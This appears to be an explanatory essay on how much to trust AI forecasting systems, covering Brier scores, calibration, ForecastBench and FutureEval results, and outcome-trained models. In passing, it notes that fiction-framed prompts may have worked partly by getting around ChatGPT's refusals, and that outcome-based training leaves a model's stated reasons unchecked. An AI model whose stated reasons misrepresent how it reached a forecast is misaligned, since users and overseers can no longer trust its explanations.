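# How Far to Trust a 2030s AI Assistant's Predictions of the Future

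## What is an AI oracle, and what makes a forecast good?

An AI oracle is an artificial intelligence system that only answers questions. It does not act on its answers by, for example, buying shares or booking flights. The term comes from research on AI safety, where *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) treats this restriction as a way to limit the harm a powerful AI could do. An oracle can still answer questions about the future. People already ask ordinary chat assistants such questions, and by the 2030s an assistant that replies with a probability may be an everyday tool.

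Suppose a woman is thinking of buying a flat beside an unfinished metro line. She asks her assistant whether the line will open to passengers before 1 July 2033, and the assistant answers "70%".

That answer could be a forecast, meaning an inference from evidence. The assistant has found articles about the tunnelling, the contractor's record and how similar lines turned out, and this evidence seems to support 70%. She might instead take the answer for a report, like one from a friend who had stood on the platform on opening day. Or it might be a performance, in which the assistant says what such a friend would say, although nobody has seen opening day yet.

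No one can report on the future as fact. Sherman Kent, who served on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, explains why in *Words of Estimative Probability* with the example of an officer briefing on a foreign airfield. The length of the runway is a fact, because a reconnaissance aircraft has photographed it. The officer can only estimate that the airfield is military, but people on the ground know whether it is. No one may know yet whether the foreign government will lengthen the runway, because the government itself may not have decided. Similarly, if the city council has yet to vote on the last of the money for the metro, no search will find the result of the vote.

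A language model can, however, easily play someone who has seen the future. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, found that ChatGPT-4 forecast better when they asked it for fiction whose characters look back on the events in question, but models in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) did better with a direct question. The characters haven't witnessed anything, so if the story is accurate, it is because the model inferred well from evidence that existed when it wrote the story.

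### Croesus at Delphi

In Herodotus's *The Story of Croesus* (translated by Peter Aicher, 2013), Croesus, king of Lydia in the sixth century BC, tests seven oracles before asking whether to attack Persia. He sends messengers to ask each oracle, on the hundredth day after they leave home, what he is doing that day. On the day, he stews lamb and tortoise in a bronze pot, thinking nobody will guess it. The priestess at Delphi replies in verse that she can smell tortoise and lamb cooking in bronze. Croesus declares Delphi genuine, sends it a fortune in gold, and asks about the war.

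*Compromising improves forecasting*, a paper on modern forecasting tournaments, presents Croesus's test as their ancestor. The test did resemble a tournament in one respect, because Croesus put the same question to rival oracles and compared their answers with a known result. But he asked about the present, when the tortoise was already in the pot and somebody could have seen it. He then trusted Delphi about the future, which nobody could see. A user who checks an assistant on established facts and then relies on its forecasts is likewise trusting it on a kind of question the check didn't cover.

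According to Herodotus's *Histories* (1920, translated by A. D. Godley), the oracle at Delphi told Croesus that if he attacked the Persians he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, lost, and destroyed his own. When he complained, the priestess answered that he should have sent again to ask whose empire the god meant. Her answer was reasonable, but the prophecy would have come true whether Croesus won or lost, so it told him nothing about which would happen. It also set no date, so it wasn't refuted when the first battle ended at nightfall with no clear victor. Delphi had also told him that he would reign until a mule became king of the Medes, which he took to mean forever. The mule turned out to be Cyrus, who had a Median mother and a Persian father. An answer is of no use beforehand if the oracle can settle its meaning afterwards, because no outcome can prove it wrong.

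A forecast with a clear event and date can still be vague about the odds. In March 1951 Kent's office published an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. The head of the State Department's planning staff had understood them to be far lower, and when Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. He proposed a table that assigned a number to each phrase, so that "probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points. One colleague objected that this gave language a bogus precision.

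Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times in September 2026 that predictions are guesses, not facts. In her book *Prophecy*, she takes the wide spread of published odds on an AI catastrophe as a sign that such numbers carry little information about the world. She is right that a forecast is not a fact, but it can still be informative or uninformative, and people can check which if the question is settled within their lifetimes. Some of the odds she discusses cover the years up to 2200, so people alive today may not be able to check them.

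### Questions that resolve

Forecasting tournaments avoid Delphi's trick by writing questions that must have a clear yes or no answer. The American intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran one from 2011 to 2015 with hundreds of questions. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* gives the example of whether the Turkish government would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013. The question specifies who must act, what they must do and by when. Forecasters say that such a question *resolves* when it is settled whether the event happened. A *forecast*, in the strict sense, is a probability for an event of this kind. The metro question nearly qualifies, but it would still need to specify whether three stations out of twelve count as an opening.

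A natural starting point is the *base rate*, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. If 30 of 100 comparable metro lines opened on schedule, the base rate is 30%. But it is hard to decide which lines are comparable. Counting all metro lines, only those with finished tunnels, or only this contractor's could give three different figures. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) describe how much worse this problem is in politics in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. An analyst of the Syrian civil war has only a few earlier wars to compare it with, and they are not very alike.

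Researchers often compare AI forecasts with two human benchmarks, superforecasters and prediction markets. *Superforecasters* are people whose measured record in forecasting tournaments is among the most accurate. In the Good Judgment Project, the team that won IARPA's forecasting contest four years in a row, they were the top 2% of forecasters each year. In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 60 cents can be read as a 60% chance.

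### Calibration and discrimination

Allan Murphy, a pioneer in checking forecasts, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good, according to the World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research. It can match the forecaster's own best judgement, match what then happens, or help somebody make a better decision. A forecast can be good in one of these ways but not another. For example, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season matches what happens but doesn't help anybody make a better decision.

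*Calibration* is how closely the probabilities in a set of forecasts match how often the predicted outcomes occur. According to *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, about 20% of the forecasts made at 0.20 should be for outcomes that occurred, about 30% of those made at 0.30, and so on. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, a paper on predictions of the COVID-19 pandemic, names weather forecasters and the members of the Good Judgment Project as well-calibrated groups.

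But calibration is easy to achieve. If 60 of 200 unfinished metro lines will open on schedule, an assistant that gives every line a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 30% of them do. The woman considering the flat learns nothing from it about her own line. A second assistant gives 90% to 50 of the lines, of which 45 open on time, and 10% to the other 150, of which 15 do. It is also calibrated, but it has *discrimination* too, which means it gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not.

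Poor calibration is the easier of the two defects to repair. If events that an assistant puts at 60% reliably happen 80% of the time, a user who knows its track record can read 60% as 80%. This kind of correction doesn't help when an assistant gives every event a 30% chance, because its forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

### Scoring a probability

The *Brier score* is the usual way to combine both qualities in one number. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all the questions, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Over the 200 metro lines, the assistant that always says 30% scores 0.21, and the one that tells the lines apart scores 0.09.

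Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, got a similar contrast from real forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It had rained on three of ten occasions. The forecaster's actual probabilities scored 0.19, against 0.42 for saying 30% every time. (Brier counted the errors for rain and for no rain separately and added them, so his figures are double those on the modern scale.)

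His main concern was that forecasters "play the system" and study the scoring formula when they should be studying the weather. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%. A forecaster who says 0.7 can expect a score of

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

One who exaggerates and says 0.9 can expect

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

So honesty gets the best expected score, whatever the true chance is. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The forecaster can't control the first term. The second is zero only when *f* equals *p*, and it grows equally in both directions, so when the true chance is 0.7, an underconfident 0.5 is penalized as much as an overconfident 0.9.

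A score with this property is a *proper scoring rule*: its expected value is best when forecasters report the probability they believe, provided that the report does not itself affect the event. Some sensible-looking scores lack this property, such as the distance between forecast and outcome without the squaring. If the true chance is 70%, an honest forecast of 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.42 under that score, while a false claim of certainty receives only 0.30. Training or paying forecasters by that score would therefore teach them to overclaim.

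A Brier score is hard to read because its units are squared probabilities. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, therefore propose the *Brier Index*:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

Perfect foresight gets an index of 100. Someone who answers 50% to every question has a Brier score of 0.25, whose square root is 0.5, and so gets 50. On ForecastBench, a running test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.086 becomes an index of 70.6. This is not the percentage of questions they got right. A forecaster who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time, but has an index of 51.

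The index has a flaw that its inventors missed at first and corrected in March 2026, after readers pointed it out. On a single question it amounts to the unsquared distance, so it also favours false certainty. With ten independent questions, a forecaster's best strategy is already very close to giving honest probabilities, and ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions.

A good Brier score is easier to get when the events are rare. If events happen 1% of the time, a forecaster who always says "1%" will score about 0.01 without any insight. An assistant's score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple base-rate forecast on the same questions.

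### Why one outcome hardly tests a probability

A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Suppose the metro line does open before July 2033. The assistant that said 70% scores 0.09, and a rival that said 90% does better with 0.01. Yet if the true chance was 70%, the rival would win this comparison seven times out of ten. It would do worse on average only because in the other three cases it would score 0.81 against the assistant's 0.49. Someone who initially thought 70% and 90% were equally likely to be the true chance should, after the line opens, raise their confidence in the 90% figure only from 50% to 56%.

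The tortoise test was in one way better than this. Almost any guess would have been wrong, so a single correct answer was strong evidence, at least that Delphi had some way to learn what was in the pot. A correct forecast of one yes-or-no event is much weaker evidence, so a fair test needs many events, preferably unrelated. If one steel shortage delays all 200 metro lines, the forecasts about them are much closer to one test than to 200.

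### Evidence about a system nobody can test yet

There is no list of resolved questions on which to score a 2030s assistant, so evidence about it has to come from elsewhere, such as measurements of present systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports one such measurement. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare across the gap. The result applies only to the systems and questions tested.

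Trends can be extended further into the future, but they are weaker evidence the further they go. Early in 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds fitted a straight line to past scores in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* and estimated that AI systems would match superforecasters in November 2026. They later estimated March 2027, and switching from the Brier score to the Brier Index moved the date to May 2027, although the forecasts themselves hadn't changed. Their wide intervals around these dates account only for how well the line fits, not for whether progress will remain linear.

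Other arguments hold for any predictor, however capable. Kent's undecided government is one example. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises another, against the whole idea of an oracle, which is that advice about an outcome can change the outcome. More computing power does not remove either difficulty. These arguments establish that some uncertainty will remain in 2033, but not how much, so the justified forecast for the metro line could by then be 70% or 97%.

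## How does an AI assistant arrive at a forecast?

A language model can answer the metro question immediately, using what its training text contained about metro lines. But that text ends at some date, the model's *knowledge cutoff*, and the most useful news about the line probably came later. Developers who want better forecasts therefore build the model into a system that searches for news, answers the question several times and adjusts the resulting number.

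Cassi AI's system led the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench ranking in July 2026, and the institute has outlined how it works. The system generates sub-questions and search queries, and keeps only relevant, recent search results. Several models then make forecasts, and another language model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a similar system in more detail in *AIA Forecaster*. They built it at the investment firm Bridgewater, and they report how much most of the steps improve its Brier score.

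### Gathering the evidence

The assistant first makes the question precise. Alur and colleagues took many of their questions from a prediction market whose titles were often incomplete, so they had a language model combine each title with the market's rules into a single yes-or-no question. In the metro case, the assistant would settle how many stations must open for the answer to be yes. It can then split the question into parts that are easier to look up, such as whether the tunnels are finished and how late the contractor's earlier lines opened.

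A simple system writes a few search queries, collects the results and passes them to the model. In the AIA Forecaster, the model reads the first results before choosing its next search, so if an article mentions a dispute over the signalling, it can search for the dispute. On ForecastBench questions, the system scored 0.123 without search, 0.117 with a fixed set of queries and 0.114 when the model chose its own. These gains are small, but on 64 prediction-market questions that were still open when the system ran in August 2025, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Search probably mattered so much more on these questions because the model's knowledge was by then more than a year old.

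The system must also discard articles that are irrelevant or out of date. Janna Lu, who supplied news to twelve models for *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, noticed that articles a few years old often confused a model even when their dates were included. When the system is tested on past questions, it must also remove anything written after the event, which could reveal the answer.

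A base rate can come from a short calculation. One question for the AIA Forecaster was whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, or about 730 weeks, so the model calculated the chance of its falling in any one week as roughly 0.13%. That makes about 0.6% over a month, so the base rate for survival is over 99%. But swimmers break records mostly at major events, and the Paris Olympics were about to begin, which was good reason for a forecast below the base rate. The model gave 97%, and the record survived.

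### Turning many forecasts into one

Two runs of the system on the same question can give different answers, because one may miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate. The AIA Forecaster therefore makes ten attempts, and even a simple average of them is more accurate than relying on one. Suppose one attempt gives the metro line a 90% chance of opening on time and another gives it 50%. If the line opens on time, their penalties are 0.01 and 0.25, or 0.13 on average, while the averaged forecast of 70% gets 0.09. If it doesn't, the attempts average 0.53 and the 70% forecast gets 0.49. Averaging the forecasts lowers the penalty by 0.04 either way. It can't remove an error that all the attempts share, though, and Alur and colleagues found only a modest further gain when they went from five attempts to 15.

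They also tried having a language model combine the ten forecasts. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the methods scored as follows:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.1182 |
| A model picks the best of ten attempts | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and gives its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Average of ten attempts | 0.1140 |
| A model searches again to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

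Models that judged the ten forecasts directly did worse than a plain average, apparently because they gave too much weight to unusual opinions. In the last method, the model finds a point on which the forecasts disagree, such as the base rate, and looks it up. The system uses the new forecast only if the model is highly confident in the change, and otherwise keeps the average.

The final step corrects the number for known over- or underconfidence. Alur and colleagues found their models too cautious, with forecasts that stayed too close to 50%. They pushed them outwards with a method called *Platt scaling*. If the forecast is *p*, the corrected forecast is

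*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ), where *a* = √3, or about 1.73.

A forecast of 50% stays the same, 60% becomes 67%, and 70% becomes 81%. Applying this adjustment to the average of ten attempts improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a bigger gain than the extra searching gave.

Alur and colleagues suspect that the caution comes from training chat models on human feedback. That can't be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters' median forecasts were also most accurate after almost the same correction (*a* = 1.72). Pooled forecasts tend to be too cautious when each forecaster has only some of the evidence.

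The correction makes a bad forecast worse. If the metro line does not open on time, raising the forecast to 81% increases its penalty from 0.49 to 0.66. The correction would also worsen an overconfident system's forecasts, and Lu found that her models were typically overconfident about events they rated as likely. One of them, Qwen3-32B, assigned near-certain probabilities to events that happened about half the time. A developer therefore needs a system's track record before correcting its forecasts.

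### Training on outcomes

All these steps work with an off-the-shelf model. Developers can also train a model to forecast, using questions that resolved after its knowledge cutoff, so that the developers know the outcomes but the model doesn't. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, describes how the forecasting company Mantic did this with about 10,000 questions. Mantic's software first gathered research on each question. The model then made eight attempts at it, and each attempt earned a reward based on its Brier score. Training made the model more likely to reason as it had in the better-scoring attempts.

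A model learns little about forecasting from a single outcome, just as a single outcome is a poor test of its skill. If an event has a one-in-six chance, a forecast of 17% is right, but a forecast of 1% scores better whenever the event doesn't happen. Honest probabilities score better overall only across many questions.

Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and tested it on questions from a tournament that the forecasting site Metaculus ran in the second quarter of 2025. On a logarithmic scale where perfect foresight scores 100 and always saying 50% scores 0, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best frontier model in the comparison. The average probability it gave to what actually happened (the geometric mean over the questions) rose from about 65% to about 69%. When Mantic left out the research and its forecasting tools,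 training added only 3 points. Some of the training questions date from after the tournament, so the model may have learned about the test period from them.

Good training questions are scarce, so Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used software to write them from daily news in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. The questions are open-ended, so a model might have to name the winner of an election rather than say whether a given candidate will win. According to *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, training on the raw questions made the models worse, and the questions were useful only after careful selection.

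An earlier abstract of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that, after training, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) forecast as well as gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion. Its accuracy and calibration both improved, and it made up fewer facts on a test of ordinary factual questions. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reports that a 14-billion-parameter model matched or beat the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 and became much better calibrated.

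### Halving the common cold

Scott Alexander tried two commercial forecasting systems in the summer of 2026 for his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and he asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance, citing 212 sources, after a five-minute run that cost $8. Its explanation was that several things must all go right. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of work on vaccines have failed. The project's own plan puts products at least five to seven years away, and people may not bother to use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness. The United States also has no routine count of colds, so a halving would be hard to demonstrate.

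A rival system from Preseen answered 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on how the ambiguous wording was read. Alexander was pleased with the match, though he noted that the ideal test would be to wait until 2040.

The match is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the three forecasters are not independent. AI forecasting systems usually run on frontier models, which have learned from much of the same text, and they search the same web. In tests that Mantic describes for Thinking Machines, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar predictions that combining them helped little. The superforecaster presumably relied on the same published research. If that research leaves out a promising approach to colds, all three forecasts will be too low.

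Forecasters can also easily agree on a small number. Anyone who thinks the project is unlikely to succeed will say 10% or less, but a funder who believes 10% should expect twice the benefit of one who believes 5%. Forecasters may also give similar numbers while answering different questions. One may estimate the chance that colds halve, and another the chance that anyone can confirm it. The difficulty of counting colds lowers only the second chance.

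### Answers from an imagined future

The woman with the metro question could instead tell her assistant to answer as an assistant in 2035 would, then ask it when the line opened. It might reply that the line opened on 14 March 2032, after some signal problems.

In the spring of 2023, Pham and Cunningham asked ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, about events of 2022. For the Oscars, one prompt asked directly who was most likely to win, and another asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Research assistants gave each prompt to each model 100 times. ChatGPT-4 named the correct Best Actor, Will Smith, in 19 of the direct answers and 97 of the stories. It named the correct Best Actress in 13 direct answers and 42 stories, and the correct Best Picture in 2 direct answers and 18 stories.

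Refusals explain part of the gap. When asked directly about Best Actor, ChatGPT-4 named a single actor only 26 times, and 19 of those answers (73%) were right. Refusals don't explain all of it, because only 13 of about 60 direct picks for Best Actress were right. The test was also smaller than it looks, because a hundred stories about one award still concern one outcome. The Oscar results therefore cover five questions.

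ChatGPT-4 might also have seen the real results in its training. Pham and Cunningham checked by asking for things it could not have predicted, such as winning lottery numbers and the last four teams in a college basketball tournament, and it failed. For *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* (2024), a revised version of the paper, they repeated the experiment once the training data included 2022. Accuracy rose, often to 100%, and they concluded that the earlier answers had been real predictions. This argument doesn't apply to the most striking result, because in 2023 all 100 stories had already correctly given Best Supporting Actor to Troy Kotsur, so accuracy could not rise.

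The results on inflation were weaker. ChatGPT-4 refused to predict it directly. The figures in its stories were mostly wrong when an unnamed economist recited them to students, and came closer when the speaker was Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve. They were still nearer to the inflation consumers expected than to actual inflation, and they got worse when the prompt mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

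The method did poorly in Lu's later test, which gave her twelve models the same news and asked for forecasts both directly and through a story. The story was a conversation between the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock on the day the question resolved. Lu had to specify that they were never wrong, because otherwise the models sometimes wrote them regretting a mistaken forecast. Only the two Qwen3 models sometimes forecast better with the story. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199. Lu's models were generally willing to answer directly, so the stories used in 2023 may have helped largely by getting around refusals.

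An answer in the voice of 2035 can still contain a forecast, if it rests on evidence and the user can turn it into a probability for a definite event. She could ask for 100 stories and count how many have the line open by July 2033. But the count may overstate the probability, because a model that gives the opening a 70% chance might write one into every story. Details that go beyond the evidence, such as 14 March and the trouble with the signals, are fiction. A single story in which the line opened in March 2032 also leaves out the 30% chance that it won't be open by July 2033, which could leave the woman living beside a building site.

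### Do the written reasons explain the number?

An assistant usually gives reasons with its forecast, but in the AIA Forecaster they can't fully explain the number, because the system changes it after the model has written them. In one example from Alur and colleagues, the question was whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over the next month. The model cited a base rate of about 61%, discussed interest rates and thin summer trading, and settled on 60%. Even if all ten attempts had agreed on 60%, the system's correction would have raised the forecast to 67%, and the model's reasons don't explain the extra seven points.

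Writing out its reasoning may well help a model forecast, but training on outcomes gives another reason to doubt that the reasons it states are the ones that produced the forecast. Mantic's reward depends only on the probability and what happened, so a good forecast gets the same reward whether its explanation is accurate or misleading.

Mantic's system does expose part of the calculation. As its post for Thinking Machines explains, the model has to describe several scenarios, give each a weight and estimate when the event would happen in each. The probability then follows by arithmetic. For the metro line, the model might give 75% to a scenario in which the council approves the money and the line has a 90% chance of opening on time, and 25% to one in which the council refuses and the chance is 10%. The forecast is then

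0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

The woman can see that most of the uncertainty is about the council's vote, and she can raise the forecast to 90% herself if the council approves. She still can't see why the model put the chance of approval at 75%.

FutureSearch's explanation of its 7% forecast for the common cold has no such arithmetic. It lists four obstacles but gives no probability of the project overcoming each one. If the project had an independent 50% chance of overcoming each obstacle, it would succeed about 6% of the time. If each chance were 70%, it would succeed 24% of the time, and the same explanation would fit. A reader can check the claim that the United States has no routine count of colds, but can't tell from that how much the claim contributed to the 7%.

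## How accurate are AI forecasts today?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as expert human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. The main evidence comes from live tests, in which systems forecast events that haven't happened yet. There is less evidence on whether events that a system gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. An ordinary assistant may also be much less accurate than the top-ranked systems.

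### ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. Software writes the dataset questions from templates and public data series, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent incidents. The market questions come from Polymarket, Metaculus and similar platforms, where people have already put a price or a probability on the event.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It reported a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, Cassi's. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These p-values are too high to rule out equal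 accuracy, but they don't establish it, because a test with too few questions can give high p-values even when the forecasters differ in skill.

AI systems had already caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. The institute thinks language models may have an advantage on these questions because the work is largely looking up data and calculating base rates. Market questions more often require judgement about one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first publicly named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on those too. The institute warned that the ranking could change as more questions resolve, and said the wide margins of error were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

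### FutureEval

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of contests between AI systems, called bots, and professional forecasters it chose for their track records. In spring 2026 the bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days per question and could discuss it with each other, but the bots couldn't see their forecasts.

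Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other 198 questions, so a bot couldn't get into the team through good luck on the questions that decided the match. It then combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and scored the bots on each question as

100 × ln(*b* / *h*),

where *b* is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and *h* is the probability that the humans gave it. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each season so far. The last column converts it into the probability that the bots would have given an outcome to which the professionals gave 70%.

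| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons but not in either of the last two. The p-value for summer 2026 was 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. This p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the professionals could still be somewhat better or worse. In spring, the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise, and Wilson found no significant change between the two seasons.

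Wilson reported in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) that the spring match was close. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by more when they won. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though these samples were small.

Individual professionals also remain hard to beat. When Metaculus ranked forecasters individually, professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four. Combining forecasts may help the bots more than the professionals, because the professionals have already read each other's forecasts and corrected some of their own mistakes.

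### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open forecasting contest in which people and AI systems compete individually. Each season has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and an AI system from the start-up Preseen came third. In the summer Cup, which ended on 5 September, AIs came first, second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reported that this was the first time an AI had won. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship would spread to at least five people who had not been on board.

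Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat entries from four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million. Either expensive engineering adds little, or the top rankings still depend heavily on luck. With hundreds of entrants and so few questions, the winner is probably both skilled and lucky. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen called such tournament successes "more like exhibition results" than results from stringent head-to-head contests.

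The Cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, either. That may explain why AIs led the Cup the same summer four professionals finished ahead of every bot in FutureEval. The Cup's scoring also rewards forecasters for being close to the truth for as long as possible, which suits a bot that can check the news at any hour.

### Is the human benchmark out of date?

The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions once, in July 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench was comparing improving AI systems with two-year-old human forecasts. The superforecasters had also worked mostly alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, which makes them more accurate.

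The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Its benchmark already has one advantage of a team, because it is the median of 39 people's forecasts. FutureEval answers the objection better, because its professionals forecast the same questions as the bots in the same weeks and could talk to each other. In July Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that the professionals had won every season by a large margin, but they did not do so in the spring and summer 2026 results, which Metaculus published later.

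To compare forecasters who answered different questions in different years, ForecastBench takes each forecaster's Brier score on the market questions and subtracts the market price's score on the same questions. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster did better than the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis posted on a forum without peer review, reconstructed the calculation. On the 57 resolved market questions from their round, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score, on later questions, is −0.0220.

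This comparison is fair only if the market was as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. If prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, the same lead over the market takes more skill now, and the comparison underrates the AI. The mix of questions could also matter, because the average entry does better relative to the market when the price is close to 50%. But when Dominus corrected the superforecasters' score for this, it moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

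Comparing published scores across dates can also be misleading. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The index fell because ForecastBench adds the market's average error over the whole pool of questions before calculating it, and that pool had become harder. An AI system whose score rose from 74 to 76 over those months would have improved by more than those two points.

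Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test what the institute thinks they do. The institute's examples included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster with a database can make good progress on either question. This doesn't undermine the result on those questions, but it is a reason not to assume the result applies to the unusual questions that governments and companies ask.

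### Can the systems beat the market?

Every market question on ForecastBench comes with the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so a system can score well by repeating that price. Good Judgment pointed out that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given, and asked whether the leading systems were forecasting or just repeating the market price.

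Dominus calculated what somebody would score by submitting the price unchanged. The institute also runs its own basic models on the same questions with and without the price, which gives a measure of how much it helps. On the Brier Index for market questions, where always answering 50% scores 50, the results in August 2026 were:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Basic models without the price | 51.5 |
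| Basic models with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The basic models were little better than a coin toss without the market price, and when they were given it, their forecasts were less accurate than the price itself. The superforecasters also had the price, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed "about right".

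Dominus then tested whether each of 527 entries was better or worse than the market. Of these, 442 were significantly worse, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, a few entries among so many would seem to beat the market by luck. By Dominus's count, 90 entries might have been about as good as the market, and about two of those should look better than it by luck alone. Before the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were the only two that did.

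Dominus argues that the uncorrected results for these two deserve some weight, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is a good argument for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start. It is weaker for Cassi's system, because the institute singled it out in July for topping the ranking, and the August data include the questions that had put it there.

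The 442 failures are also weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem. ForecastBench compares forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, which is ten days newer and more accurate than the price given in the question, so a system that copied the older price would usually score worse than the market. But even when measured against the older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than copying it.

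An AI can thus be level with superforecasters without demonstrably beating the market. Cassi's lead over the market was 0.022 and the superforecasters' was 0.017, a very small difference. Before any correction for the other 525 tests, the 95% intervals ran from 0.006 to 0.040 for Cassi's lead and from 0.002 to 0.035 for the superforecasters', but after the correction, neither lead is large enough to rule out luck.

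The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. By Good Judgment's account, the AI did as well as the market but no better, and according to its written reasons, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the rate cut of September 2025, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s and the AI had dipped below 90%. This one decision is weak evidence for Good Judgment's conclusion that people can see where a market is wrong. The company also says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the Fed, which would be much stronger evidence, but it has an interest in that claim because it sells their forecasts.

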